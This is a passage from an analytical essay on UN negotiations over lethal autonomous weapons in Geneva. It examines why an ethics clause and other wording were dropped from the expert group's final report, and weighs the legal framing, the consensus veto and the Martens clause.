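Turkey publicly asked for the narrower reference to law. On 31 August its delegate objected that adding "international law, in particular" took the paragraph beyond IHL, which she called the body of law that governs the conduct of hostilities. She also argued that a broad, undifferentiated reference to international law causes difficulties for states that, like Turkey, have not joined Additional Protocol I. Similar wording had been in the December draft, so the phrase she objected to was not entirely new.

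In the same debate, the United Kingdom stressed the "primacy of international humanitarian law" and praised the convention for bringing together diplomatic, military, legal and technical expertise. It did not ask for a narrower text in that statement.

It is harder to find out who wanted the ethics clause removed. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the report, but doesn't say which of them sought which cut. The chair circulated a revised draft on the morning of 3 September, and none of the fifteen delegations that reacted to it before lunch mentioned the clause. He had already scheduled the paragraphs on control for an informal meeting that evening, and delegates may well have settled the matter there.

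The American delegate did give a reason that could apply. According to the UN's transcript of that morning, he wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and to mark clearly anything that was not one. In 2025 the United States had also warned against a "subjective approach" that each state would implement differently, according to Reaching Critical Will. A delegation with these concerns might well object to an undefined ethical duty in a list of measures for complying with the law, but it could have addressed the concerns by giving ethics a separate paragraph.

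### Rival explanations

Alternatively, the text may be confined to the law of armed conflict because of the convention's purpose. States wrote the convention to restrict weapons in armed conflict, and the group's mandate was to work "in the context of the objectives and purpose of the Convention". However, the subject first gained attention in the UN Human Rights Council, and governments chose to move it to the weapons convention in Geneva. The legal framing therefore took hold partly because they chose a forum with this purpose.

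That purpose has sometimes allowed for concern about soldiers. In 1995 the parties banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before armies widely adopted them. Such lasers can be very precise, and the main objection was to their effect on enemy soldiers. Delegates could put this objection in legal terms because the law of war already prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The dignity argument is harder to put in those terms, since a soldier killed by an autonomous weapon does not necessarily suffer more than one killed by a rifle.

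The consensus rule offers another explanation. Pakistan's delegate recalled in March that the group's 2023 session ended with delegates deleting almost everything of substance from the report, sometime after one in the morning, when they were being asked only whether they could live with each passage. Belgium's delegate feared another "deleting through consensus spree", according to the UN's transcript. An ethics clause is easily lost in such a process because any government can object to it and few will risk the whole report to save it.

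The timing favours this explanation. The forum, mandate and legal framing stayed the same throughout the three years, and the draft still contained the ethics clause at the start of the last week. The difference that week was that every government had to accept a final text.

States' interest in weaker rules also explains more of the cuts than the legal framing does. The group dropped the wording on predictability and related terms, although it would have helped users comply with the law. The chair also removed a paragraph telling states not to manufacture or acquire autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. If legal relevance had decided what stayed in the text, that paragraph should have been among the least likely to be cut. The chair explained on 3 September that some delegations would not accept "shall" in the paragraph because it sounded like treaty language, while "should"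 might weaken existing obligations.

The wording on bias suggests that the legal framing does not sideline every social question. It raises the concern that software may make more errors about some groups than others, and the final report kept some of it. According to Acheson, some observers had urged the chair to tie algorithmic bias more closely to the rule of distinction. A social concern that can be restated as a problem of legal compliance therefore stayed in the text, while the ethics clause was removed. The December wording on bias may also have survived because it was undemanding, calling only for states to reduce bias "as much as possible".

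| Change in the text | Does the legal framing explain it? | Do the veto and an interest in weaker rules explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics clause dropped | Yes | Yes |
| International law narrowed | Only in part, because human rights law is law too | Yes |
| Predictability and related terms dropped | No | Yes |
| Paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful weapons dropped | No | Yes |
| Some wording on bias kept | Yes | Only if the wording cost its opponents little |

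The veto and the interest in weaker rules therefore better explain what happened in the last week, while the legal framing better explains why there was only a brief reference to ethics to delete after twelve years of discussion.

### The case for arguing in legal terms

Governments with different religions and moral traditions have already accepted the basic rules of the law of war, and they can follow a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. The philosopher Jacques Maritain described something similar in the 1940s, when people with opposed beliefs agreed on a list of human rights on condition, he reported, that nobody asked them why. If negotiators first had to settle what makes killing by machine wrong, they might never agree on a rule about it.

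This is a good argument for writing the result as law, but a weaker one for leaving out dignity. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the UN Charter both refer to human dignity without defining it. Rosert and Sauer add that proportionality and unnecessary suffering are vague too.

Legal rules also give officials something to enforce. An inspector could examine a target profile to see whether it describes people, and a prosecutor could charge a commander who used a prohibited weapon. Neither could do much to enforce a duty to give ethics due regard. International law is often hard to enforce, but with a definite prohibition, engineers at least know what not to build. Belgium's delegate told the group in March that commanders want a clear framework because they will be held accountable if something goes wrong, and that developers want guidance on their legal risks.

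Moral objections can enter a negotiation in legal form. The Holy See told delegates in August that its concerns went well beyond compliance with IHL, and quoted Pope Leo XIV's view that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation". It then proposed banning autonomous weapons that target human beings or whose use can be expected to kill civilians incidentally. The second part is far stricter than the rule of proportionality, which allows some civilian deaths if they are not excessive. Delegates could debate and reject the proposed ban like any other proposed rule.

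Translating ethical concerns into legal terms can obscure some of them, though. Current law permits soldiers to kill a half-dressed enemy who is running away, so a lawyer asking only about compliance would see no problem with a machine that always did so. People need moral arguments to judge whether the law should change. Defenders of the legal framing are right about the form an agreement should take, but some of the reasons for it have to come from outside existing law.

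### The Martens clause

Existing law explicitly refers to moral opinion in one place, the Martens clause, which appeals to public conscience. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate, proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899, when governments could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The convention's preamble includes a version, and the December draft repeated it.

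Lawyers read the clause in three main ways. On the narrowest reading, it is only a reminder to states that customary law still applies where treaties don't cover an issue. On a wider reading, a court would use it to interpret unclear rules, choosing the more humane meaning. On the widest reading, public conscience can make a weapon unlawful even if no other rule does.

In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the Martens Clause an effective means of dealing with the rapid evolution of military technology, but did not declare nuclear weapons unlawful based on the clause alone. Russia had argued in the proceedings that later treaties had made the clause redundant, and the United Kingdom that it could not create a prohibition without a separate rule of customary law. An opponent of autonomous weapons who relied on the widest reading of the clause would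 probably meet the same objections.

Rosert and Sauer think appealing to the clause is worthwhile but risky. Because lawyers dispute its effect, invoking it starts another legal argument, and it suggests that dignity matters only once it becomes law. Belgium's delegate was less worried, and spoke in March of "ethical considerations or the dictates of public conscience" as though they were the same. If they are the same, deleting the ethics clause changed little, because the convention's preamble still refers to public conscience.

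In the wording of the December draft from the GGE on LAWS, the clause also applies only "in cases not covered by" the convention, its protocols or other agreements. A future protocol that allowed autonomous weapons to attack people under certain conditions might count as covering the case. Governments could then argue that the clause's appeal to public conscience no longer applied. Opponents of such attacks would be much safer relying on a prohibition in the protocol itself.

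### Ethics elsewhere in the United Nations

The General Assembly has allowed more discussion of ethics. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists a separate session on ethical considerations at the Assembly's talks in May 2025, alongside sessions on legal, humanitarian, security and technological matters. Delegates there could raise moral objections without presenting them as questions of legal compliance.

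But these talks lasted two days, and nobody was drafting rules. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly called on the convention's parties to work towards completing the expert group's set of elements, "with a view to future negotiations". The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* reports that the group's chair had told the May talks that the Pact for the Future, a declaration world leaders adopted in 2024, also asked his group to deliver as soon as possible. The drafting therefore stayed in Geneva, which had no separate session on ethics like the one in New York.

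Human rights bodies took up the moral questions earlier. Christof Heyns brought the dignity argument to the Human Rights Council in 2013, and in 2022 the council commissioned a study of how new military technology affects human rights. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the main treaty on civil and political rights, said states should not develop or use autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" unless it had been established that their use conformed with the right to life and other international law. The committee took compassion seriously, which the Geneva drafts never explicitly did, but its test was still legal conformity. A human rights forum may still keep the legal framing, although it starts from law in which dignity is more prominent.

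Another drawback is that these bodies do not negotiate weapons treaties. The Human Rights Committee's comments influence courts and lawyers, but governments can disregard them, and several states with large armies reject the idea that human rights law should govern battlefield attacks. Moving the discussion to these bodies would give moral objections a fuller hearing but probably less influence over the weapons.

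An easier remedy would be to hold a separate session on ethics in Geneva before delegates draft any prohibitions. This would also be a fair test of whether the legal framing sidelines ethical questions. If governments heard the ethical case against letting machines target people and still refused to ban the practice, the legal framing could not be the main obstacle to a ban.
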